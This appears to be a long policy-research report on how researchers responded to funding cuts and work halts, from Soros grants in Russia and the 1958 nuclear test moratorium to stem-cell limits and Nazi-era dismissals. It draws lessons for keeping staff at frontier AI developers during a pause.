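These programmes paid weapons scientists to do different work, whereas the Soros grants paid people to continue their own research. In that respect, the programmes are closer to a pause in frontier AI. A government could similarly pay AI researchers to work on a permitted subject during a pause. This might stop them from joining a developer in another country, but it would not keep them in practice at training large models. For the weapons scientists, losing practice was an advantage, because the West did not want their teams to regroup.

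### Late grants in American laboratories

American biomedical researchers who lose a grant are much better off than Russian scientists were in 1993. Tham and colleagues studied late R01s, the main research grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised a staff member's chance of having no US job by about 3 percentage points.

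Tham and colleagues also express the 3 points as a 40% increase. The share of people with no US job rose by about 8 points even in laboratories without a funding gap, and a gap made that rise roughly 40% larger. The figure doesn't mean that 40% of the staff left.

The effect is far smaller than the 41 points that Ganguli estimated for the Soros grants. An American postdoc whose lab ran out of money could often find another lab nearby, so most would have kept a job in the country without help. In the Russian provinces there was often no other source of research money. A retention payment can change the decisions only of people who would otherwise leave, and Russia had many more of them.

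Bridge funding temporarily pays staff between two regular grants. Gaps in funding of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. This may be because people start looking for work at once, or because a small laboratory with no money for wages has already laid off its staff by then. Either explanation implies that bridge funding has to be in place before the grant expires, since an offer in the third month would come too late for a technician who has already taken another job.

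A university doesn't know in advance which grants will be renewed, so if it promises wages to every laboratory, it will end up paying for some whose grants never return. Bridge funding is also fairly expensive for each person it retains. Three months' wages for the median laboratory with one R01 would cost about $42,000. If such a laboratory employs five people, a university would have to bridge about seven laboratories to keep one additional person in US employment, at a cost of nearly $300,000. That money would also pay for three months of research by everyone else, so only part of it is the cost of retention.

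That cost may still be reasonable if lost researchers are hard to replace. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, reviewed evidence from earlier shocks and concluded that science recovers more easily from losing buildings and equipment than from losing people. They recommend helping scientists stay in research and return to Ukraine after the war.

Laboratories with several grants already have a form of bridge funding. If each grant independently has a 20% chance of lapsing, a laboratory with two grants has only a 4% chance of losing all its money. A university could spread the risk more widely by keeping a reserve for all its laboratories. In most years only some of them would need it, though the reserve would fail if every grant lapsed at once.

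### When another funder takes over

Researchers who keep their posts may still have to change their work. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examines cases from 2001 to 2017 in which federal funding for a narrow field of research temporarily fell by at least 40%. It uses records from 22 American universities that show everyone paid from a research grant and the source of the money.

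Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, but researchers' total funding still fell by 14%. They published about 15% fewer papers, with the largest losses among basic and highly cited work. Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, although the additional patents tended to be of lower quality. They also became much less likely to found a high-tech company. Researchers who had recently won a grant were largely unaffected, presumably because they didn't need a new one yet.

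The shift to patents makes sense because companies usually want rights to the research they pay for. When a company owned a university patent, it had also funded the research in over 40% of cases.

The fall in publications came entirely from faculty, whose employment had not changed when grants were late. When federal money disappeared, some of them published less and moved towards work that a company would pay for. These changes would not show up on a university's staff list, where professors would appear unaffected by either late grants or lost federal money.

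Officials sometimes count on companies to replace public research funding. In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, and gave higher corporate funding as one of its reasons. Babina and colleagues' results suggest that companies replace some of the lost money but fund somewhat different research.

### The American research cuts of 2025 and 2026

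The NIH made 12,588 awards in 2025, 22% below its average of 16,099 a year from 2015 to 2024, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF. The number of R01s fell by 24%, or 1,319 fewer than expected. The NIH also supported fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016.

These counts of grants do not show how many people lost their jobs or left. Some laboratories will have had other grants, and total funding can fall by less than the number of awards if each award is larger.

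Surveys of what researchers intend to do give much higher numbers. Granted AI, a company blog and a weak source, cites a poll in the journal *Nature* in which 75% of researchers working in the United States, and nearly 80% of early-career scientists, were considering leaving the country. The blog also says that the number of US-based scientists looking for jobs abroad had risen by 30% in a year. Applying for a job is stronger evidence that someone will leave than a poll answer, but applicants may still receive no offer or turn one down.

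None of these figures measures departures, but the earlier funding gaps give a very rough idea of how much departures could differ from intentions. If each of the 1,319 missing R01s would have supported five people, and 3% of those people lost or left US employment as a result, the total would be about 200, perhaps half of whom would go abroad. This estimate is probably too low, because the laboratories in the earlier study eventually got their grants back, and their staff could look for work at other laboratories that still had money. In 2025 many laboratories lost funding at the same time, so there were fewer places to go. But even ten times the estimate would be a tiny share of American researchers.

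To measure the real effect, we will need tax, census or publication records like those Tham and colleagues used to study the earlier gaps. Those records take years to accumulate. Until then, a large drop in grants to early-career researchers is a more worrying sign than the poll, because trainees were the most likely to leave when money was merely late.

### Could retention payments hold frontier AI staff?

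The Soros grants succeeded mainly where scientists had few alternatives. Ganguli explains this with a standard economic model of how people choose an occupation. In simplified form, a researcher stays if:

*pay in research + retention payment + value of doing the research > pay elsewhere*

A payment changes a researcher's decision only when the outside offer is better by less than the payment. For a chemist in provincial Russia, $500 was often enough. A year's salary probably would not keep an AI researcher whose offer from a rival is many times that. Moscow is a better comparison for frontier AI than the provinces, and Ganguli found no evidence that the payments kept people in science there.

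The grants also helped because inflation had wiped out Russian scientists' savings and they could hardly borrow. Those who wanted to continue in research might otherwise have had to leave it to buy food. A one-off payment could prevent that even though it was tiny compared with a lifetime's earnings. Most frontier AI staff don't have this problem. A well-paid engineer can live on savings for a year while choosing between jobs, so an employer who wanted to influence that choice would have to compete with the whole value of the outside offer.

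A pause would also remove one reason to stay, because researchers could no longer do the paused work. Soros let scientists return to the work they cared about, whereas a company that suspended its largest training runs would be offering its researchers money in place of that work. Some of them might therefore be more likely to stay for interesting research that was still permitted, with enough computing power to do it properly, than for a larger bonus. The weapons-scientist programmes also offered alternative research, but the survey evidence doesn't show how well this worked.

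Continued pay, promised early, would probably do much to keep less sought-after staff in place. The American trainees did not have extraordinary outside offers, and their laboratories mostly needed a few months' wages. A developer with revenue from existing products could guarantee salaries on the day a pause began, unlike a university waiting for a federal decision. A small company that depended on investors would be more like the laboratory with one grant. A reserve shared among several such companies would not help much, because a pause would stop all of them at once.

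The guarantee would also have to last as long as the pause. The $500 grants still had an effect several years after people spent the money, but that may have been partly because Russian institutes slowly became able to pay their staff again. If the guaranteed salaries ran out during a pause, staff would face the same decision as when it began, with skills further out of date.

None of these programmes tested what a company would be most likely to offer: a large payment that employees receive only if they are still there when work resumes. Soros paid in advance and did not ask for the money back. A deferred payment would give people a stronger reason to wait, provided they believed that the pause would end and that the company would still be able to pay. It would be least effective at keeping the few researchers whom rivals most wanted, because a rival could add the lost payment to its offer.

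## What did researchers do when their line of work was halted?

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban. The halt lasted almost three years. The weapons laboratories stayed open and kept paying their scientists, who were barred from only part of their work. In that respect, the test halt resembles a pause in frontier AI more closely than the collapse of Soviet science does. But the weapons scientists worked on government contracts, much of what they knew was secret, and no private employer could have offered them the same work.

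The University of California ran both laboratories that designed nuclear explosives, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Their staff could still calculate, design and do experiments without nuclear explosions. Los Alamos also conducted secret experiments with yields so small that the government did not count them as tests. Time's *The Atom* describes frustrated specialists who learned what they could from old data and developed theories they could not check.

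### Did the weapons scientists leave?

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned early in the halt that people were drifting away from test work. He also noticed that they were less keen to plan hypothetical tests, understandably, since nobody could tell them whether the tests would happen.

Bradbury encouraged some of this drift. He planned, within a year, to move about 10% of the testing effort to reactors, nuclear rockets and a new way of generating electricity. He also lent test specialists to the rocket programme, saying he wanted to keep a valuable team together. The specialists stayed at Los Alamos, but later in the halt he thought the test division was so busy with rockets that it would struggle to support weapons tests again.

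William Ogle, one of the researchers who moved to other work, had taken part in every American nuclear test series and had spent more than a quarter of the previous twelve years away from home. When testing stopped, according to Time, he shifted easily to nuclear rockets and used his weekends to build a ranch house with his sons. When testing resumed, he returned as scientific deputy to the commander of the Pacific tests.

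Frank Shelton, a technical director in the Defense Department's nuclear weapons organisation, resigned during the testing halt to study weapon effects at a division of Kaman Aircraft in Colorado. Shelton (1992) recounts in *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer* that he returned as a contractor when the Soviet Union resumed testing. A staff list would have shown him as a loss, although his skills remained available.

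The few existing headcounts show growth. The three main divisions in the Los Alamos administration building had 390 people in the financial year 1956 and 524 in 1962, according to a document in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). At Livermore, the safety department grew every year from 1959 to 1962. Livermore also complained of a manpower shortage during the halt, which suggests that its scientists still had work to do.

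These figures don't show that the same people stayed. The 1962 count was also taken after testing had resumed, so the number could have dipped in between. Still, the figures make a mass exodus unlikely. The warnings seem to have been right that scientists would leave test work, but mostly wrong if anyone took them to mean that the laboratories would empty.

### How quickly did testing resume?

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and set off 45 explosions in 65 days. The United States carried out an underground test in Nevada on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere over the Pacific until 25 April 1962.

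Two weeks is misleadingly short because the planners had resumed preparations before the Soviet tests started. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), the official history of the episode, describes plans from late 1959 to keep the Nevada site ready to test within 90 days. By mid-1960, some of that effort had shifted to detecting other countries' underground explosions.

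Testing in the Pacific took longer to resume because much more had been lost. The scientists were still there, but the United States had dismantled most of the equipment and organisation for its tests, and the military task force that ran the Pacific operations had weakened from early 1959 and then ceased to exist. The ships, aircraft and island bases were no longer in place, nor were the people who knew how to run them together. John Foster, a former director of Livermore, wrote in the foreword to Ogle's history that resumption was "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". Foster wanted to persuade readers that the country should stay ready to test, but the fact that the Pacific took seven months longer than Nevada supports him.

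American weapons scientists later cited this moratorium as evidence that expert judgement could deteriorate in as little as three to five years without tests. The moratorium lasted less than three years, so it can't have shown that directly.

### The promise attached to the 1963 treaty

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could continue testing underground. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, feared the treaty would make the country complacent. They supported it only on four conditions, known as safeguards:

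- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories with research programmes that would "attract, retain, and insure the continued application of our human scientific resources"
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

President Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances on 10 September, including one that the government would maintain strong weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19. The assurances helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and many senators followed him.

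The Defense Department told the Senate that keeping good scientists depended mainly on the research they were allowed to do, then on their buildings and equipment. It also mentioned training and sabbaticals. Its standards were adequate budgets, modern facilities, "positive personnel policies" and research broad enough to interest able people. The promise to retain scientists didn't mention bonuses or guaranteed jobs.

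The money came quickly. In October 1963 the AEC raised its planned spending on weapons for the year by $95 million, to $783 million, and more than doubled its testing budget. It also asked Congress for $17.9 million for twelve building projects. These included a chemistry building at Livermore and a larger cafeteria, because the existing one had 178 seats in an area where 2,600 people worked.

Some members of Congress doubted that buildings would persuade scientists to stay. Craig Hosmer, a supporter, wanted to give leading scientists "eyeball evidence that something is going on", but asked whether a health and safety laboratory would excite them. John Anderson asked whether the AEC was using the treaty to revive projects that the budget office had already rejected. The general in charge of the weapons programme admitted that the health laboratory had lost out to higher priorities in earlier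 years, but insisted that Los Alamos needed it.

Foster, who then ran Livermore, took the risk of losing staff more seriously. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that his scientists were young, with those holding doctorates averaging under 40, and that outside employers wanted them. Livermore had nevertheless recruited more people with doctorates in the past year than in any other. He planned to keep staff by expanding basic research, and to find new ones through a summer programme and a graduate school that the University of California had just opened with about 85 students.

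Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests had its own budget of about $121 million over 20 months, and then $20 million to $25 million a year. The aim was to carry out the first test of an existing weapon within two months of a decision to resume, the first test of a new design within three months, and the first test of a weapon's effects within six.

We can't tell how well the promise itself worked, because the treaty never stopped the scientists' main activity. They moved their tests underground and did more of them. A company would be in a similar position to these laboratories if a pause still allowed a good deal of research. New buildings would be a poor substitute if the pause stopped everything its researchers cared about.

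The readiness plan also shows that such promises can weaken over time. In 1976 President Ford reduced the requirement to be ready for prompt atmospheric testing to a "basic capability", partly because readiness was expensive and underground tests had answered most of the questions. In 1993 Congress banned any spending on maintaining that capability.

### Two voluntary halts in biology

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They wanted time to consider the risks and proposed an international meeting. About 140 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The NIH issued detailed rules in June 1976.

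The main halt therefore lasted about seven months. It covered only some of the experiments in any laboratory, so researchers kept their grants and worked on something else. They had little reason to change employers, because the request applied to everyone and came from leaders of the field.

A local halt in the same field had a different effect. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT until February 1977. Tom Maniatis, a young biologist at Harvard, had moved his work to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island because of the dispute. He took a post at the California Institute of Technology in 1977 and returned to Harvard a few years later. One person's career proves little, but he could avoid the city's rule by moving a few hours' drive away, which nobody could have done in 1974.

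Researchers also travelled for single experiments. In 1978 American rules required a more secure facility than Walter Gilbert's group had at Harvard, so the group spent a few weeks at a British government laboratory and then returned.

The pauses in influenza research also began voluntarily. In January 2012, 39 researchers announced that they would stop certain experiments on bird flu for 60 days while governments discussed the risks, but the pause lasted until January 2013. American researchers had to wait slightly longer, until their government had published new rules on what it would fund.

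In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for a wider group of experiments on influenza and two other viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. It gave no end date, and lifted the pause in December 2017. NIH director Francis Collins said then that the pause had originally stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since made exceptions for ten.

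The remaining projects didn't restart when the pause ended, because each needed a new review. Officials approved the first two in 2018, but in early 2019 the money was still only about to arrive. Their leaders, Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands, still ran their own laboratories and had other research to do in the meantime. We can infer little from this about their students and postdocs, who couldn't have waited four years for a particular experiment and still finished their training on time.

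### The American limits on stem-cell funding

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells only if scientists had created the cell line before that date. A cell line is a population of cells that researchers can keep growing and share between laboratories. Researchers could still work on newer lines, but they needed other funding. President Obama removed the limit in March 2009.

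Although the policy was restrictive, Furman, Murray and Stern point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that it also allowed the first federal funding for this research. Scientists content with the older lines therefore gained money they hadn't had before, while anyone who wanted to work on new lines had to do so separately.

The separation was expensive because privately funded work could require a separate laboratory with new staff, equipment and supplies, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Fred Gage, at the Salk Institute in San Diego, kept his job there but said he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from his other research. The Edinburgh and SRI researchers who changed subject had also done less work in their original fields.

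In the published version of their study, Furman and colleagues (2012) estimate how much American research suffered. They started from the important early papers on these cells and traced every later paper that cited them. They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off that was discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not cover. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how American and foreign research developed in the two fields.

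By one estimate, American researchers published 35–40% fewer papers on embryonic stem cells than they otherwise would have.

Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research caught up between 2004 and 2007, while the restriction was still in force. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely. The shortfall was also smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude, partly from interviews, that leading universities found other funding and that some researchers used collaboration to work under more permissive rules.

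Other money was available by then. In November 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the federal limits increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to pay. Even if that is true, a young researcher at a less famous university could still have received nothing, since donors tend to support people they have heard of.

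The study counts papers, so it doesn't show what individual researchers did. A missing paper could mean that its author had moved abroad, changed subject, or spent a year equipping a second laboratory. The comparison also assumes that the two fields would have developed similarly in the United States and elsewhere. That is plausible but uncertain, because RNA interference was easy for thousands of laboratories to adopt, while embryonic stem cells were difficult to obtain and grow.

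### Did stem-cell scientists go abroad?

Rules on stem cell research varied by country. According to *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*, Britain let scientists create new lines under a strict licensing system, while Germany banned their creation but allowed scientists to import lines made before a certain date. An American who objected to the federal limits would therefore have had more reason to move to Britain than to Germany.

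Roger Pedersen moved to Cambridge from the University of California, San Francisco. He announced his departure in July 2001, a few weeks before Bush's decision on stem-cell policy, when nobody knew what the policy would be. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, two prominent mouse geneticists, left the US National Cancer Institute for Singapore in 2006. They complained about shrinking budgets as well as the stem-cell rules. They returned to the United States in 2011.

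These cases attracted much attention because the scientists were well known, but they do not show that many others followed. Aaron Levine, a specialist in science policy, studied the question more systematically by surveying stem-cell scientists about where they would like to work. He also examined why China and Singapore appealed to them. Such preferences can help a government decide how to attract researchers, but a scientist may like the rules in Singapore and still stay in Boston because of a partner's job, or because no one in Singapore has offered a post.

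In a Dutch survey on animal research, reported in *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, most respondents said they would consider moving if their country no longer allowed their work. The question was hypothetical, so the survey, like the poll of scientists in the United States, measured interest in moving rather than actual moves.

Collaborating abroad was an easier way around the rules. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* scored countries on how strict their rules were, giving the United States a 2 and more permissive countries lower scores. The table shows the average score of the countries that American researchers worked with.

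| Research | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating new embryonic stem-cell lines | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| Turning stem cells into specialised cells | 1.76 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| RNA interference (comparison) | 1.95 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

Researchers who created new embryonic stem cell lines most needed partners working under permissive rules, and they had such partners. As conditions in the United States improved after 2005, their partners' rules became more like the American ones. However, the score was lowest before Bush's policy took effect. That may be because Congress had already banned federal funding for creating new lines in the 1990s, or it may be chance, since the study found only 37 papers of this kind over eleven years.

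### How do the halts compare?

The table compares the halts by the four conditions that affect who stays: pay, the chance to continue elsewhere, a known end date, and demand from other employers.

| Halt | Length | Did pay continue? | Could the work continue elsewhere? | Was there an end date? | Demand from other employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | 2 years 10 months | Yes | No | One year at first, then uncertain | Some, for general technical skills |
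| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | 7 months | Yes | No, the request was worldwide | A meeting in early 1975 | Very little |
| Stem-cell funding, 2001–2009 | 7 years 7 months | Yes, but not from federal money for work on newer lines | Yes, abroad or with private money | No | Universities and a few small companies |
| Influenza, 2012–2013 | 1 year | Yes | Hardly, as the leading groups had all agreed to stop | 60 days, which they missed | Very little |
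| Influenza, 2014–2017 | 3 years 2 months | Mostly, from other grants | In principle, without US federal money | No | Very little |

Pay continued in some form in every case, and no record shows a large part of a field leaving. In Russia, by contrast, scientists were still allowed to work but lost their wages. Most of the researchers whose work was halted also had other interesting work at the same institution, so these cases can't show how long people would have stayed on full pay with nothing comparable to do.

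Researchers moved mainly when a halt applied only in one place, as Maniatis and Pedersen did. During the worldwide halts they had nowhere to move, but those halts also involved small groups who broadly agreed with the decision. A worldwide pause in AI would have to bind companies and governments that might not agree with it, so the compliance of a few dozen biologists is weak evidence about whether it would hold.

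The announced end dates were unreliable. The influenza researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, and Eisenhower's one-year pause lasted almost three. Few people seem to have left because of either extension, perhaps because they were still being paid. Staff with better offers elsewhere might be less willing to wait if a pause were extended a second time.

None of these cases involved companies that were competing to hire one another's staff and had to stop their main work. Stem-cell companies existed, but the federal limits did not apply to research they paid for themselves. Livermore and Los Alamos were rivals, but both worked for the AEC and had to stop testing at the same time.

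The weapons laboratories later faced stronger competition for staff. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test since September 1992, and in 1993 Congress created a programme to preserve the skills needed to design and maintain the weapons without testing. In 2002 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that the laboratories were struggling to keep their best technical people and replace those who left. They blamed uncertainty about the future of the work and attractive private-sector jobs. The scientists still had salaries, but by then computer companies and other employers were offering better ones. The end of the Cold War had also made weapons design less appealing, so the testing halt was only part of the problem.

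## How long does the loss of researchers hold a field back?

A field that struggles to replace the scientists who leave, as the American weapons laboratories did, can keep shrinking after whatever made them leave has ended. With fewer senior researchers to supervise them, fewer students finish their training and join the field. The field then produces less research, which makes it harder to win funding and attract new students.

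An invented example shows when this happens. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, and each year five leave or retire and five former students replace them. If 40 supervisors leave at once, the remaining 60 lose three people a year and train three, so the field stays at 60. If each supervisor then trains twice as many students, and there are posts for them, the field grows by 5% a year and returns to 100 in about 11 years, plus the time it takes to train the first extra students. But if the field loses funding because it is smaller, and trains only two replacements a year, it keeps shrinking.

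The decline feeds itself only if each step leads to the next, and any of them can fail.

| Step | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|
| Departures leave fewer supervisors | Most of those who leave are trainees or technicians |
| Fewer supervisors train fewer students | The remaining supervisors take on more, or students train in another country or discipline |
| Fewer students reduce the field's output | Established researchers keep publishing, or people arrive already trained |
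| Lower output reduces funding | A funder pays because it wants the field to grow, as the Alvey programme did at Edinburgh |
| Less money puts off new students | Students enrol anyway, as they did in Russia while researchers in their thirties were becoming scarce |

The steps also take years. A field that loses its doctoral students may publish as much as before until its professors retire, so its publication count is a poor early warning of the loss.

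### Doctoral students in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. The law covered most university professors, because they were civil servants. By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there, he replied, "There is really none any more." Berlin lost 5 of its 13 professors, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

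The dismissed professors made up 18% of all professors but produced 47% of the group's recent work, weighted by citations. Their average age was 43, compared with 50 for those who stayed.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to measure how much doctoral students depend on their professors. The dismissals changed the quality of the professors for reasons unrelated to the students. Comparing students at strong and weak departments would be misleading without such a change, because the best students choose the strongest departments. Waldinger compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in those that did not, using all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938.

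He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work from before the dismissals. The table shows the estimated effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ.

| Outcome | Average student | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 points |
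| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Wrote work that others cited | 30% | +16 points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

If a department's quality fell by one standard deviation, an average student's chance of becoming a full professor would drop from about 19% to 9%. These estimates probably understate the harm, because the records include only students who finished their doctorates.

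Most vacancies took years to fill, because few suitable mathematicians were without a post and the German states did not want to pay a new professor while still paying a pension to the one they had dismissed. Someone who trained in a weakened department in 1936 might have gone on to teach for 35 years.

### The professors who stayed

Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, found no sign that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts published less after losing good colleagues, although he had expected a drop. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as other theoretical physicists. In the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), even the loss of very distinguished scientists made no difference to the output of others in their department.

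According to the 2009 working paper, losing a co-author reduced an average scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The effect came entirely from people who had written together in the previous four years. Mathematicians rarely wrote papers together, so Waldinger could not test the effect on them. The abstract of the published article includes only the result for departments, so the co-author figures are less secure.

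Many of these co-authors worked at different universities. A chemistry professor at Göttingen could lose half his department and still write to his collaborator in Munich. Waldinger used this to explain why the losses hurt students but not professors. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, he argued that a department matters much more to young researchers because they do not yet have a professional network outside it.

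The finding about colleagues describes the output of each person who stayed, so it doesn't show that the departments coped. If the seven remaining mathematicians at Göttingen had published as much as before, the department's output would still have fallen by 59%, assuming everyone had been equally productive. It would have fallen further if the best people were among the ten who had left.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

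*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the later destruction of many university buildings by Allied bombing. It estimates that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

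The average mathematician dismissed in 1933 would have been 90 in 1980. Almost all of those dismissed would have retired long before then, so their own missing papers can't explain a loss that lasted so long. Their departments must also have lost the students they would have trained and the colleagues they would have attracted. This is the best evidence that a loss of researchers can sustain itself.

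This evidence, though, is about departments rather than whole fields. Göttingen could fall behind Munich for fifty years without mathematics as a whole suffering, especially since many of the dismissed professors went on working in the United States. Waldinger's working paper also cites research that found the dismissals contributed only mildly to American science overtaking German science.

Buildings recover faster partly because a government needs only money to replace them. After the Russian invasion of Ukraine, Ganguli and Waldinger found physical damage at 22% of the country's top universities, while about 5% of its most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. The German results suggest that the loss of scientists could matter for longer than the damage to buildings. But some of those scientists may still be supervising students in Ukraine, and others may return.

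### When a leading scientist dies

The dismissals came with a dictatorship and then a war, so evidence from ordinary times is useful. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. It followed their co-authors at medical schools, about 47 per scientist, and compared them with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died.

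After a scientist died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for the standing of the journals, fell by 5–8% and showed no sign of recovering. The drop became statistically clear only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest this delay arose because the co-authors were still using the scientist's last ideas, and many did not have to apply for a new grant until then.

Co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost 12%. Those who had worked in the same place as the dead scientist lost no more than those elsewhere, which agrees with Waldinger's results for Germany. Losses were also no greater when the dead scientist had close links to the panels that award federal grants. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think that the survivors mainly lost a source of ideas. The effect was largest for younger co-authors and absent among those with more than about 25 years' experience.

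That study followed only people who had worked with the leader, so its evidence of permanent harm may not apply to the whole field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, used the deaths of 452 eminent scientists to study the effect on everyone else in their subfields as well. It defined each small subfield by the subject matter of its papers, and so included researchers who had never met the scientist who died.

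Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The fall looks larger, but collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. Weighting the two changes by their share of the subfield gives:

*0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%*

This is close to the 5.2% rise that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers' gains grew over time and fully offset the collaborators' losses within five years.

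Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central problems, but drew on more recent research and seldom cited the scientist who had died. Their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader on the leader's own subject. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the remaining collaborators were close-knit or had influence over grants and journals.

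A leader's death can therefore harm the people around them and still leave the subfield better off. A field that lost most of its senior people might not benefit, though. Each of these subfields lost only one person, the grants continued, and thousands of trained biologists in neighbouring subjects could move in without anyone's permission. At Göttingen, by contrast, the government had removed more than half the department and decided who could replace them.

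Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to "big science", in which a few large teams share very expensive equipment. Training frontier AI models is closer to that than to running a biology laboratory. If several leading researchers left a frontier AI developer, their colleagues might get a chance to try other ideas, but an outsider with a better idea would still need many expensive chips to test it.

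### Computing students after the dot-com crash

A field also depends on what people outside it expect. Shares in internet companies collapsed in 2000 and 2001, and many programmers lost their jobs. According to the Computing Research Association, which surveys North American computing departments, the number of students starting computer science degrees at research universities fell from about 16,000 in autumn 2000 to about 8,000 in autumn 2007.

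The number graduating fell later, because students who had enrolled during the boom were still finishing. Bachelor's degrees in computing fell from about 59,000 in 2003–04 to 38,000 in 2008–09, according to US government figures. The total did not pass its 2003–04 peak until 11 years later, in 2014–15, about 14 years after the crash.

Jobs recovered much sooner than enrolments. A task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, reported in 2006 that more Americans worked in information technology than at the height of the boom. Enrolments had hardly begun to recover by then. Many students had heard that companies were moving programming jobs to India, and those choosing a degree at 18 were more likely to have seen news of layoffs than employment statistics.

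A degree takes about four years, so students who respond to today's job market can easily misjudge the one they will graduate into. Those who enrolled in 1999 graduated during the slump, and many who stayed away in 2004 would have found plenty of work in 2008. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, and it can cause a long shortage after a brief shock.

The crash had a smaller effect on research. The number of doctorates in computing roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007, partly because graduate school is more attractive when jobs are scarce and many doctoral students came from abroad. Professors also kept their posts, so departments could still teach when undergraduates returned.

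A pause in frontier AI could discourage students in a similar way, and some might stay away after it ended. But most would be choosing a general computing degree, which would still lead to other jobs. A doctoral student who had planned a thesis on training very large models would have more reason to choose another subject.

### What makes a loss temporary?

The share of senior people who leave matters a great deal, but no study identifies a threshold beyond which a field can't recover. The biomedical subfields made up for the loss of one leader within five years, while German departments that lost a large part of their staff were still behind after almost fifty. Many losses would fall between these cases.

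Recovery also depends on whether the field keeps training new researchers. If it admits no students for two years, it loses two year groups, but the same supervisors can teach the next one. After ten years without new students, many of those supervisors will have retired or their knowledge will be out of date. In frontier AI, universities could go on teaching during a pause, but nobody new would learn the skills that people pick up by working on very large training runs.

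A field can replace its teachers if the knowledge survives somewhere else and researchers can reach it, as happened when newcomers revived neural-network research in the 1980s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied how the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed restricted this access. Foreign research still existed, but much less of it crossed the border, and scientists cited recent work from abroad less often. The decline in cooperation reduced both basic research and its use in new technology.

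Frontier AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so the same thing could happen between companies. If one developer's team broke up, a rival might still know how to do the work, but it would have little reason to teach anyone who wanted to rebuild the team.

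## Would frontier AI staff stay with their employers during a pause?

The American weapons laboratories seem to have kept most of their scientists during the testing halt, when no private employer could offer the same work. A frontier AI developer's rivals do the same kind of work, so they could hire its staff to continue it unless they had paused too.

### What keeps staff with a developer now?

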